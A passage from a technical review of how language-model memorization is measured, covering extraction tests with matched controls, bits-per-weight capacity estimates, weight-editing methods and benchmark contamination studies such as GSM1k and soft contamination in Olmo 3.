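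The Brunson result has two weaknesses. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that prompts the original software marked as successful often failed to produce the text, so they instead accepted a prompt if the tokens of the text had an average probability of at least 90%. Over 23 tokens, that can mean a probability of only about 9% for the whole remark. The prompt also contained several of Brunson's words, which the definition allows. Schwarzschild and colleagues never got a ratio above 1 in their own earlier controls, which used random strings and recent news sentences, though they ran these on different models from those in their main results. One success on an unseen quotation still shows that a ratio slightly above 1 is not enough to show memorization, but it does not settle whether a ratio of 3 would be.

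### From a comparison to a threshold

A matched comparison makes this kind of check systematic. The researcher collects candidates, which are known or suspected members, and controls, which are non-members of the same kind, with the same source, format and length. Both go through the same procedure and receive a score, usually the probability of the suffix given the prefix. For a candidate s and N controls, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues calculate

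p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. The researcher sets a limit in advance, say 5%, and claims that the model has memorized s only if p̂(s) is at or below that limit.

Suppose the candidate is a newspaper article from before the end of training and the controls are 99 later articles from the same paper. If three controls score at least as high as the candidate, then

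p̂ = (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04,

and the researcher can claim memorization. With five such controls the value is 0.06 and there is no claim. The limit works because an unseen article of the same kind would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking by score. It would land in the top five, and cause a false claim, 5% of the time. This reasoning uses only ranks, so it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

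With 99 controls, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, however high the candidate scores. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls. The rate applies to each candidate separately, so a researcher who tests a hundred unseen articles at 5% should expect about five false positives. The rate is also an average over all the control sets the researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a nominal rate of 0.1%, the true rate lies between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of such sets.

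If a prompt reveals the text, the controls score as high as the candidates, so the threshold rises. The matched comparison therefore doesn't need a list of forbidden prompts. Like the LiRA attack, it is a form of membership inference, but it compares many texts on one model rather than many models on one text.

### How often short matches mislead

To measure the effect of length, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the end of training in December 2023, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or 50.

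| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Member suffixes reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a suffix must exceed for a false-positive rate of about 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Members above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

In the greedy test with 10-token suffixes, the false-positive floor is about 24% (1.84 / 7.54) of the apparent extractions, but the comparison cannot identify which extractions are false. With 50-token suffixes, false positives nearly disappear. The model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain older text. When predicting a single next token, the model was correct for 65% of members and 58% of controls, so a one-token match is very weak evidence.

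The last two rows use probabilities instead of greedy decoding, and there the order reverses. Unseen 10-token suffixes are often so predictable that a suffix needs a probability near 1 to stand out as training text. Unseen 50-token suffixes almost never have a noticeable probability, so even a probability of one in a hundred thousand suggests that the text was in the training data. A study that only counts matches will find more in short texts, although the long texts contain more evidence of memorization.

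Length is only a proxy for unpredictability, though. Susan's phone number is too short for any rule that requires 50 tokens, but if the model had memorized it, the model would produce it noticeably more readily than other ten-digit numbers used as controls.

### Changing the beginning instead of the text

The prior-aware metric, published in February 2026, addresses predictability without any unseen texts. It keeps the suffix s and changes the prefix. Tiwari and colleagues call a suffix memorized with its prefix p if

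P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n.

The first condition is ordinary extraction. In the second, P(s) is the suffix's average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data (5,000 in the main experiments). "John Doe" is fairly probable after many prefixes, so its ratio is low. The ratio was only 3 for the name of the prosecutor Leon Jaworski after "special prosecutor", and 1,560 for the model number of an obscure computer power supply. Tiwari and colleagues set n separately for each model, based on the average ratio of texts they considered easy to predict.

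They applied the metric to OPT and Llama models with up to 13 billion weights. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. Failures were most common among four-token names of people, places and organizations. About 40% also failed in a set of passages that each occur only once in the training data, which had been thought safe for studying memorization. The share that passed generally fell as the models grew.

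These percentages are not false-positive rates like those from the matched comparison. The metric filters out suffixes that are common everywhere, but it may count a suffix as memorized when it follows from its prefix by a rule. For example, "26, 27, 28" is nearly certain after a list that counts to 25 and improbable after a random prefix, so the ratio is high even though the model needs no memorization to produce it. Testing the metric on unseen lists of numbers would reveal this error. The metric may also miss memorized text, such as a license that the model has memorized from thousands of files, because that text may be probable after many prefixes. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold guarantees no particular false-positive rate, and they present the metric as a way to audit known texts. It also requires a sample of the training data, and so far they have tested it only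 on base models, which have not been trained as chatbots.

### How much of a book a model has memorized

Averages over a large collection are little help to an author who wants to know about one book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers are known to have used. They chose half at random, and the other half included works by authors who were suing Meta, along with popular and obscure titles. For each book, they slid a window of 100 tokens through the text, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that a model would produce the second 50 tokens when given the first 50. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 windows.

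A suffix counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Coverage is the share of a book's text, measured in characters, that lies in at least one extracted suffix. Most books had less than 2% coverage in Llama 3.1 70B, but *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* had about 96%. The next table gives coverage, in percent, at higher minimum probabilities. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

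| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three models were trained on Books3, so the presence of a book in the data does not determine how much of it a model memorizes. Size doesn't fully explain the differences either. Llama 3.1 70B had 49% coverage of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had about 4% and 6%. Popular books tend to have the highest coverage, probably because websites quote them. A low average can conceal extensive memorization of individual books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only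 about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also looked for false positives. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, completed only four short sections of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had very likely seen elsewhere. Llama 3.1 70B completed only the copyright notice of *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel from 2025.

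Completing 50 tokens at a time falls well short of reproducing a book, because the person prompting the model must already have the text to supply the prefixes. For *Harry Potter*, though, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the book's first line. They used beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once and keeps the best, and fed the model's output back to it as the next prompt. With no further help except for some chapter headings, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, which scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The team describes this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

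### Memorized and out of reach

The 0.1% minimum was a cautious choice. To find out how low it could be, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired four books from Llama's training data with later books by the same authors. For *The Hunger Games*, the control was Suzanne Collins's 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They first removed passages quoted from older works. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model can readily reproduce. They then ran the sliding window over both books in each pair and set the threshold at the highest score in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

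For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. The share of each book above its threshold was 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Coates's book. The fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, had only one window above its threshold.

Even a probability of 10⁻²¹ can be evidence when it covers 50 tokens in a row. It corresponds to an average of 38% per token, and the model never predicted the author's own prose that well for that long in the later novels.

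Extracting such a passage at least once with 95% probability would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose to call a text extractably memorized only if it passes the matched comparison and a realistic number of attempts will almost certainly produce it. If 100,000 attempts are allowed, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets this definition word for word, compared with the 68.5% that the model has memorized by their test. If up to five tokens may differ, the extractable share rises to 18.7%.

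How much text can be extracted also depends on the method. Using about as much computation as 20 random attempts per passage, a version of beam search recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, including 1.8% that random attempts would not have recovered within 100,000 tries. Better search methods may recover more. The distinction between text stored in the model and text in its output matters in court, where the two kinds of copy may have different consequences.

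### When no good controls exist

The false-positive rate of a matched comparison is only as trustworthy as the match. If the controls are less predictable than the candidates for some reason other than training, the threshold will be too low and the test will produce too many false positives. Controls taken from newer texts may be less predictable because they mention people and events that were absent from the training data. Sometimes no close controls exist. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the originals, so a researcher would have to use other mysteries, or English prose in general, and disclose the substitution.

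For the books, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues claim no false-positive rate because the control is a single volume whose overlapping windows are not independent samples. A different novel by the same author might have set a different threshold. They partly address this by raising the threshold 100,000-fold for each book, and 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passes. A threshold set with one procedure also cannot be used with another. In Cooper, Lemley and colleagues' study, one passage of *Great Big Beautiful Life* had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ when the model received prefixes of 200 tokens or more. That is far below the study's own 0.1% minimum, but it would have passed a threshold of 10⁻²¹ set with shorter prefixes.

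Training text among the controls causes the opposite error. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from before 2024. At the strictest false-positive rate, removing these 12 raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44% to 3.06%. A publication date after the end of training therefore does not prove that a text is new, and a careless choice of controls can hide most of the memorization in a sample.

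A text that fails the test may still be in the model, since another prompt might extract it. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorized about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when tested with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

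## Measuring how much a model stores and where

The results of extraction tests depend on the prompt, as the two results for *Beloved* show. Two other lines of research try to avoid this problem. One measures how many bits of information a model stores about its training data, and the other looks for the weights that store that information. Either might supply a criterion for privacy, benchmarking, safety and copyright alike, since neither is specific to one of those fields.

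### Memorization in bits

A model that predicts a text well can be used to compress it. Standard coding methods use the model's probabilities to encode a text with probability P in about −log₂ P bits. A text with probability 0.001 takes about 10 bits, and "time there lived", with probability 0.18, takes about 2.5.

Morris and colleagues use code lengths to separate memorization from generalization. They compare the trained model M with a reference R, which represents the general pattern of the data. For a text x,

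unintended memorization = H(x | R) − H(x | R, M).

H(x | R) is the length of the shortest description of x for someone who has R, which captures the general pattern. H(x | R, M) is the length for someone who also has the model M. The difference, H(x | R) − H(x | R, M), is unintended memorization, which is what M adds about x beyond the general pattern. In total, M shortens the description of x by H(x) − H(x | M), and subtracting unintended memorization from this total gives generalization.

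Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a text, so Morris and colleagues use the models' code lengths instead. Someone with both models can use whichever predicts the text better, which gives

unintended memorization ≈ max(0, log₂ P_M(x) − log₂ P_R(x)).

Suppose R captures only the pattern of American phone numbers. It gives Susan's number a probability of one in ten billion, so encoding the number with R takes 33.2 bits. If M gives the number a probability of 1% after her name, encoding it with M takes only 6.6 bits, so M has memorized 26.6 of the 33.2 bits. The prompt-based ratio of Schwarzschild and colleagues also treats memorization as compression, but computing it requires searching for a prompt.

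### How much fits into a model

Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can hold by training models on random strings, which leave nothing to generalize. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. Models memorized small sets of strings completely, but as the number of strings grew, the total amount memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. By this estimate, a model with a million weights can hold about 5,100 such strings. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 only slightly raised the number of bits memorized per weight.

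Nobody knows the true process that generates ordinary text, so the team had to approximate it with a strong model trained on much more text. Across hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights, the team found that a model memorizes until its capacity is full. With more data, unintended memorization falls as the model begins to generalize. The 2025 abstract called this turning point "grokking", which usually means a sudden late improvement on unseen examples. The abstract of the later conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, describes the same turning point without that word.

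Other experiments give capacities lower than 3.6 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts and found that the models could store 2 bits of knowledge per weight in a form they could use for other tasks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' procedure to random labels and got about 0.8 bits per weight. Capacity therefore probably depends on the kind of data and the training as well as on the model.

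### Less than one bit per page

Take the model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity is

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits,

or 3.6 gigabytes. Divided evenly over the training data, that is about 0.002 bits per token, or just under one bit for a page of 500 tokens. If a good reference model needs 3 bits per token, storing the page completely takes 1,500 bits. The model cannot have memorized most of its training data.

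But a model need not divide its capacity evenly. The same 28.8 billion bits could hold 19 million such pages in full, about one in every 1,600, and nothing of the others. Or they could hold more than 800 million phone numbers, if linking each number to a name took no extra bits. At the same rate as the pages, a novel of 100,000 tokens would need 300,000 bits. That is about a millionth of the capacity of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, so the model could memorize *Harry Potter* without any noticeable effect on its average.

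*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) warns, for much the same reason, against broad statements about what AI models memorize. The average can rule out the claim that a model contains its whole training set, but it cannot show that a particular page is missing from the model.

### The choice of reference

The bit count for a single text depends on the reference. In the *Great Gatsby* example, Llama 1 30B gave 32 tokens a probability of 35.2%, which corresponds to 1.5 bits. A reference that gives all 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary equal probability would need 479 bits, so the model would have memorized about 477. A reference model that writes good English but wasn't trained on the sentence might need 96 bits, which would reduce the memorized amount to about 94. A reference trained on websites that quote the sentence might give it a probability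 of 50%, or 1 bit. The memorized amount would then be zero, even though the tested model is the same and still produces the sentence.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, show that most memorization scores can be written as a comparison of this kind, and conclude that "the reference decides what counts as memorization". For their own reference, they split the data randomly into halves and train one model on each half with the same recipe. The model trained on the second half is the reference for texts in the first. Anything the models learn from both halves cancels out. Averaged over many random splits, the result equals counterfactual memorization measured in code length, but a rough estimate needs only one pair of models instead of hundreds of models.

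The researchers tested the idea on invented job applications. Each applicant had a portal number, which a hidden rule calculated from six details in the application. The researchers used five rules of increasing difficulty on the same applications. They then checked whether a model still favored the right portal number when given only the applicant's name and application number. With the easiest rule, the models learned the calculation within a few passes and memorized almost none of the portal numbers. When they could not work out the rule, they memorized the numbers. One model may therefore have to memorize a text that another can predict without memorizing it.

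Like counterfactual memorization, this comparison fails to detect a secret that many pages repeat, such as Susan's number, because both models learn it. The reference model can also be too weak. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) points out that a model may predict a text better than the reference because it has learned more reusable structure, seen that text, or both. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* similarly questions whether Morris and colleagues' measure can separate memorized texts from merely common ones in practice.

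Even random strings don't remove the problem entirely, because a model can learn what random strings look like in general. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model. On the largest data set, one model's adapter shortened the code for unseen random strings from 1,068 bits to about 840. The paper counted memorization only when the code for a training string fell below 704 bits, and none did, so it measured zero. If it had used the model without the adapter as the baseline, the adapter would have appeared to memorize more than 200 bits of every string, including strings it had never seen.

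### What the model could have learned from other texts

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter reference. They imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, and so relies less on memory. They call their measure contextual memorization. Let L(e) be the model's loss on a text after e passes through the data, where loss is the average code length per token. Let L* be the lowest loss on the same text that a model ever reaches when trained without it. Then

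contextual memorization = (L* − L(e)) / L*,

counted only once L(e) is below L*.

Ghosh and colleagues measure counterfactual memorization by comparing a model trained with a text to one trained without it, after the same number of passes. If the loss on the text is 0.9 for the first model and 1.2 for the second, the counterfactual score is (1.2 − 0.9) / 1.2, or 25%. But if the second model would later have reached 0.8 by training on other texts, the contextual score is still zero, because the first model has not yet done better than general learning would allow. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the contextual score never exceeds the counterfactual one.

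Most of the experiments used artificial languages with known grammars, which could supply as many training and test strings as needed. One experiment tracked three strings of different frequency during the training of Mistral-7B. By a fixed loss threshold of 0.2, the most frequent string was memorized first, after 6 passes, and the rarest last, after 12. The contextual measure reversed the order. The model could learn most of the frequent string's structure from other strings, so it took longer to do better on that string than general learning alone would allow.

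The measures also disagreed about whole data sets. Ghosh and colleagues compared them at the point in training when the model did best on unseen strings. In a language with little regularity, no strings counted as memorized under the fixed threshold, but nearly all did under the contextual measure. In a more predictable language, almost all strings counted as memorized under the threshold, and a smaller but sizable share did under the contextual measure. With more training data, memorization rose under the threshold and fell under the contextual measure. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a model cannot learn a language as well as possible without memorizing some of its training strings, which fits Feldman's argument about rare examples.

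Calculating L* exactly requires retraining the model without each text in turn. Ghosh and colleagues avoided retraining by using unseen strings of the same frequency as substitutes, which worked well in their artificial languages. Nobody knows the frequency of a web page or a novel in this sense, so finding a substitute poses the same difficulty as finding good controls for an extraction test.

### Finding memorization in the weights

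If memorized texts were stored in a separate part of a model, researchers could examine that part without needing a reference. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looks for such a separation by studying how sensitive a model is to changes in its weights.

A direction in the space of weights is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. Its curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights move along it. For a single memorized text, some directions have very high curvature, since a small change can break an exact recitation. But these directions differ from text to text, and each has little effect on the loss for most other texts, so their curvature is low on average. Directions that support widely shared skills have a moderate effect on the loss for many texts, so their average curvature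 is higher.

Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B and recorded the signals entering certain weight matrices and the gradients on the other side. From these they rewrote each matrix W as a sum of components,

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ,

where vⱼ is a pattern in the incoming signals, uᵢ is a pattern in the gradients, and Cᵢⱼ is the weight on that pair. The product of the two patterns' strengths gives the component's approximate curvature. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until they had 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this in three of the model's 32 layers.

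The edited model was tested on passages that the original could complete exactly, and the editing method was compared with two others. One, BalancedSubnet, learns from examples of memorized text which weights to switch off. The other is simpler and keeps the largest components of a matrix without considering any data. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

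| OLMo 2 7B | Web passages still completed | Historical quotations still completed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Largest components only | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet was trained on other web passages but no quotations, and the model still reproduced most of the quotations afterward. The curvature edit needs no list of texts to remove, although the researchers used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. The simple method did about as well on this model, which weakens the case for using curvature in particular. Curvature had a clearer advantage in an image classifier that had memorized wrong labels for a tenth of its training pictures. After the curvature edit, the classifier gave the correct label for 66.5% of those pictures, compared with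 58.9% after the simple method and 10.5% before any edit.

### Which abilities go with the memorized text

The edit also damaged some abilities that few people would call recitation. The next table shows how much of its original score the language model kept.

| Task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts, without a source | 74–86% |
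| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Completing memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on facts about common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed little, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest relations tested, fell by 78%.

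The loss of rare facts makes sense if the deleted components hold specific information. The loss of arithmetic is harder to explain. The model may have memorized many small sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it uses for few other tasks. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell which. If the second explanation is right, the edit removes rarely used abilities along with memorized texts. A model that calculated 2 to the power of 100 might lose the answer but keep a fact it had memorized from thousands of pages. Low curvature would then indicate that the model uses a component for few texts, which is different from the component holding information about particular training examples.

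Experiments by Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, suggest that generalizing and reproducing may not use separate mechanisms. They trained a small model on 40,000 addition problems, about 5% of which had wrong answers. At first the model gave the correct sum even for problems it had only seen with a wrong answer. Later it memorized the wrong answers but still solved new problems. Du and colleagues then read off the first digit of the answer from the model's third layer. For the problems with wrong answers, they found the correct digit about half the time and the memorized one only about 10% of the time. The memorized digit became more common than the correct one in the fourth and last layer.

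In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", and some training answers were again wrong. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal signals, it recalled the wrong answers less well, even though recalling them doesn't require identifying the mentor. The model's memorization therefore relied on its reasoning. The models tested had only four and eight layers, and larger ones may work differently, but the result is a reason to expect that removing either ability can damage the other.

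### Keeping memorization apart during training

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to make models store memorized text separately from general language ability, rather than look for an existing separation. They first trained models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. Existing methods for finding and deleting the neurons that held the repeated stories damaged the models' general ability. Deletion did less damage when the models had memorized random tokens, which suggests that memorized natural text shares more neurons with general language ability. They also proved, for a simplified network, that the usual training method favors this sharing.

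Reserving some neurons for repeated texts, and letting those texts change only those neurons, didn't work either. The other neurons learned less because they weren't trained on the repeated texts, and they came to depend on the reserved neurons, so removing the reserved neurons still harmed the model.

The method that worked divides the neurons in certain layers into a shared group, which is active for every text, and a pool of "sink" neurons. In the first experiments, the pool was 30% of the neurons. Each text has an identifier that activates the same sinks each time the text appears in training. Training on other texts tends to overwrite a text's details in the shared neurons, but the details in its sinks are better protected and accumulate. General patterns persist in the shared neurons because many texts reinforce them. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

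With the sinks deleted, the model predicted unseen stories about as well as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories, which is almost zero after normal training, rose to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. In tests on larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deletion closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories. The remaining gap suggests some memorization stayed in the shared neurons, and Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether a determined attacker could extract it.

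The method also depends on recognizing repeated text. It still worked when up to 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but much less well at 50%. A developer using it on web data would have to decide before training which near-copies count as the same text.

### Facts learned by rote and used in new ways

Even a perfect separation of memorization from generalization would leave open how to treat information that a model has memorized and can also apply. Wu and colleagues, whose models first recited invented facts by rote, show how closely memorization and generalization can be connected. The name of a fictional person's mother follows from no general pattern, so by any sensible reference the model memorized it, but the ability to give that name in answer to a new question is generalization.

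The second stage can be very small. In one run, a model memorized a hundred facts about authors, then trained on a single question about one of them, and could then answer 75% of differently worded questions correctly. The effect appeared in all eight models tested, which had between 1 and 14 billion weights. Unrelated questions did not bring out the memorized names, so the models had not just learned to output a name whenever they saw the person it belonged to. During memorization, a meaningless symbol had stood for the relation. The model's internal representation of that symbol moved closer to its representation of the real question.

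Wu and colleagues warn that brief training on a few malicious examples could make a model treat a memorized fact, such as that one person is another's mother, as evidence that she abuses her child. It is also easy to underestimate how much a model has stored. After 20 rounds of recitation, the model in the main experiment had memorized the facts but answered only 36% of ordinary questions about them correctly. After one more training pass, on questions about half of the facts, it could answer most questions about the other half.

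## Testing whether benchmark scores carry over to new problems

A company that chooses a model by its benchmark scores needs to know how well the model will do on the company's own problems. The number of bits a model has stored is a poor guide to that, because a model can't always use what it has memorized.

A model can also benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it. Suppose a benchmark consists of 200 programming puzzles, and a model that had seen none of them would solve 60%. If the training data contained 100 of the puzzles with their solutions, the model might solve 90% of those and still 60% of the rest. Its score would be 75%, which is 15 points too high. An extraction test could easily miss this, because the model may not reproduce any question or solution word for word.

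Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its questions appear in a model's training data. They can look for signs of those questions, or measure how the model does on problems it has not seen. They learn more about the model's ability from new problems, but they have to decide how different those problems should be from the old ones.

### Searching the data for the questions

Developers usually guard against contamination by searching the training data for long runs of words or characters that also occur in a benchmark question. OpenAI looked for 13-word matches for GPT-3 and 50-character matches for GPT-4.

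Filtering can miss even exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined the published training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. The Olmo team had filtered the data, but the set it used for the last stage of training still contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles. The team has since corrected the error. The copies seem to have had a modest effect. Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after the first stage of fine-tuning, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the last. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the data for the second stage, so they attribute the 10-point rise in that stage to better reasoning and only the final 4.5 points to the copies.

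Finding a benchmark's questions in a model's training data doesn't reveal how much their presence raised the model's score. Most developers of leading models also keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot search it.

### A preference for the published order

In 2023, Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a way to test for contamination using only the model's probabilities. A benchmark is usually a file of questions in an arbitrary order. A model that trained on the file may assign that order a higher probability than other orders of the same questions, because it has learned which question follows which. The tester calculates the probability of the whole file in the published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the model had not trained on the file, the published order would have only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100.

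The method's false-positive rate is known, as it is for the conformal p-value. Oren and colleagues planted test files in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion weights and could detect files of about 1,000 questions even when a file appeared only a few times. They found little evidence of contamination in the public models they examined.

The method applies membership inference to a whole file. It misses contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the model learned them one by one from scattered web pages. A positive result also doesn't show how much the contamination affected the score.

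### New questions of the same kind

A direct way to measure that effect is to write new questions and compare the scores. The best-known attempts concern GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems from 2021. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI had people write more than a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty, called GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored almost as well as before. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the old questions, as expected if those models had partly memorized them.

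Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used a less laborious method the same year. For GSM-Symbolic, they turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates so that a program could change the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse when the numbers changed, and much worse, by up to 65%, when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average; some models subtracted those five from the total.

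Those results describe the models of 2024. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave current models four versions of each of 136 simple tasks, chosen because earlier models sometimes failed them. On the mathematical and algorithmic tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 98.3% chance of answering all four versions correctly, four times each.

Researchers can also garble existing questions slightly and measure how quickly a model's performance falls. *Learned or Memorized?* did this with eight programming models and 19 benchmarks, on the theory that memorized answers depend on the exact input. It recorded each model's largest drop from one level of garbling to the next. StarCoder had some of the largest drops, up to 0.8, on the APPS benchmark, which StarCoder's developers had included in its training data. Drops on CVEFixes, a security benchmark that many researchers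 suspected of contamination, stayed below 0.1.

The paper acknowledges that high sensitivity can also occur because a model only half understands a type of problem and so fails when the problem changes. Low sensitivity is ambiguous too, since a model that does badly on the original question can't do much worse on a changed version.

Comparisons such as GSM1k use new questions of the same kind as a baseline, on the assumption that a model's score on them is unaffected by whatever it has seen. If training on leaked questions also improves a model's answers to new questions of the same kind, both scores rise together and the comparison does not reveal the problem. Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether this happens.

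### The same problem in other words

They count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test question if its wording is different but learning to solve the problem in it is enough to solve the test question. A more general problem that requires the same method also counts. They call training on such texts soft contamination.

One example comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises for beginners. The exercise is to flatten a nested list, for example by turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The benchmark's own solution works through a list of pending items. Olmo 3's training data contains a program that does the same thing with a function that calls itself. The two programs have few words in common, but a student who had understood one could write the other.

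To find such pairs, Spiesberger and colleagues used software to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They did this for all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a random 1% of the much larger pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test question, they took the closest 0.1% of the texts, selected 100 of these from each of five data sets, and asked a language model whether each was a semantic duplicate of the question. A stronger model then checked the positive answers.

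Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Easy CodeForces problems were more likely to have one than hard ones.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard these shares as lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pre-training data and the first judge missed some of the less direct duplicates. But false positives can easily inflate a count of questions with at least one duplicate. A human check of 190 pairs found that the first judge had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. The second judge will have caught many such errors, but with 500 candidates per question, an independent error rate of just 0.3% would still give about 78% of questions at least one false duplicate. This hardly matters for MBPP, where the single closest text was already a duplicate for 90% of the exercises. For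 CodeForces, the closest text was a duplicate for only 28% of the questions, so the 76% figure is less reliable.

The researchers then applied several developers' published filters to the duplicates. The 50-character search from GPT-4 did best, removing 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. Olmo 3's own filter removed 5.8%, and the one Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8%. No filter removed more than 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the methods together removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

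### Training on half a benchmark

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of the questions in one half, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. As a control, they also tested it on a different benchmark from roughly the same field.

The researchers used MBPP, ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark. Each mystery is a long story that a program generates from a tree of facts about motive, means and opportunity. The model has to pick the murderer from two suspects. To make a semantic duplicate of a mystery, the researchers either generated a new story from the same tree or changed branches that don't affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the model to learn from. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Similar texts" are the training texts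 with the closest embeddings that were not duplicates.

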